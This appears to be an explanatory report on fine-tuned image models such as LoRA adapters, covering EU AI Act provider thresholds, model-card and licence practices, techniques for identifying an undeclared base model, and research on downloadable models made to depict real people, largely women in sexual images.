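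Training a typical LoRA takes far less compute than the limit. For Stable Diffusion version 1, the limit is a third of the original training compute, or 50,000 A100 hours, so someone would have to tune the model for almost six years on one A100 to become its provider. DreamBooth's five-minute run on one A100 is 600,000 times less than the limit, and the longer run by Kumari and colleagues, an hour on four A100s, is 12,500 times less.

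Stable Diffusion version 1 may not count as a general-purpose model. The guidelines' indicative criteria are training that uses more than $10^{23}$ operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours on A100s would come to about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, below the threshold, if the processors ran at 40% of their maximum speed. CLIP doesn't meet the second criterion because it doesn't generate anything. Z-Image took 314,000 hours on faster processors, so it is probably above the threshold.

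The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. A short LoRA run can undo a concept erasure or make a model depict a real person, but in either case the person who made the change has no duties as a model provider under the Act.

Other parts of the Act depend on what a system is for. A company that turns CLIP into a tumour detector and sells it to hospitals can become the provider of a high-risk system, however little training it did. The company would then have to document the data it used and test the system's accuracy, so it would need to know a lot about CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never published.

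### The records that come with an adapted model

On Hugging Face, an adapted model usually comes with a model card, a page where the uploader can describe the model's data, limits and intended use. The uploader can also name the base model and state whether the new model is an adapter, a full fine-tune or a merge of several models, but nothing ensures that these details are accurate.

The licence of Stable Diffusion version 1 prohibits certain harmful uses and requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to pass those restrictions on. But when Benjamin Laufer and colleagues examined about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in 2025, they found that adapted models tend to have more permissive licences than their base models, often in violation of the original terms. Adapted models also tend to have shorter model cards that rely more on templates.

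LoRA files can contain records of their training. A popular training program writes the name of the base model, the number of training images and the most frequent caption words into the file. These records can help users check an uploader's description, but anyone can edit or delete them.

### Identifying an undeclared base

With access to the full weights, identifying the base is often easy. Two networks trained separately from random starting values have nearly unrelated weights. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the cosine similarity between them would typically be within about 0.001 or 0.002 of zero. If tuning instead adds an update 5% as large as the original matrix, and perpendicular to it, the similarity between the base and the adapted version is

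$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.05^2}} \approx 0.999$$

In 2024, Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues used distances between models' weights to reconstruct their family trees, including that of the Stable Diffusion family. Distance alone doesn't show which of two models came first, so they also used a statistic of the weights that tends to change in a consistent direction during training.

Someone who wants to hide the base can defeat a simple comparison. Multiplying an attention head's query and key matrices by the same rotation R changes both matrices but not the attention scores, because

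$$(RW_Q)^{\top}(RW_K) = W_Q^{\top}R^{\top}RW_K = W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

Comparing the products $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ instead of the separate matrices would reveal this particular trick.

Horwitz and colleagues also showed that a few adapted models can be enough to recover an unpublished base model. If each adapted matrix is $W_i = W_0 + B_iA_i$, their method searches for the single matrix $W_0$ that differs from every $W_i$ by a low-rank update. A developer who adds safety training as a merged LoRA and keeps the original weights secret could therefore expose those weights by releasing several versions.

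A separate LoRA file is harder to trace to its base model because it contains no base weights to compare. The shapes of its matrices narrow down the possible base models. The key matrices in cross-attention take 768 numbers per token in Stable Diffusion version 1, 1,024 in version 2 and 2,048 in SDXL. But thousands of community models share version 1's shapes, and a LoRA trained on one usually works on the others.

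If a company offers only an online service, outsiders have to compare outputs to identify the base model. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues tested this approach on language models in 2025 by checking whether a model's answers agreed with a suspected base more often than with unrelated models. Their test was right about 90% to 95% of the time when it reported a match, and it found 80% to 90% of the adapted models. Image generators would need a different comparison. One option is to prompt the service with the captions of images that Stable Diffusion has memorised. If it returns the same near-copies, it is probably built on Stable Diffusion or another model trained on the same duplicates.

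### Models made to depict real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and many were LoRA files for Stable Diffusion or FLUX. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subject of 96% of the variants.

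The people depicted ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making such a model can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer with a good graphics card. Many of the models' descriptions indicated that they were for sexual images. The count comes from descriptions and tags, so it misses models with uninformative names and those people share privately.

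Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Some users had saved the files and uploaded them elsewhere. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, often under names that hid whom they depicted. A ban on one site therefore makes these models harder to find but doesn't remove them from circulation.

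In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers images, not model files, so someone who finds a LoRA of themselves online may have to rely on the host's own rules to get it taken down.
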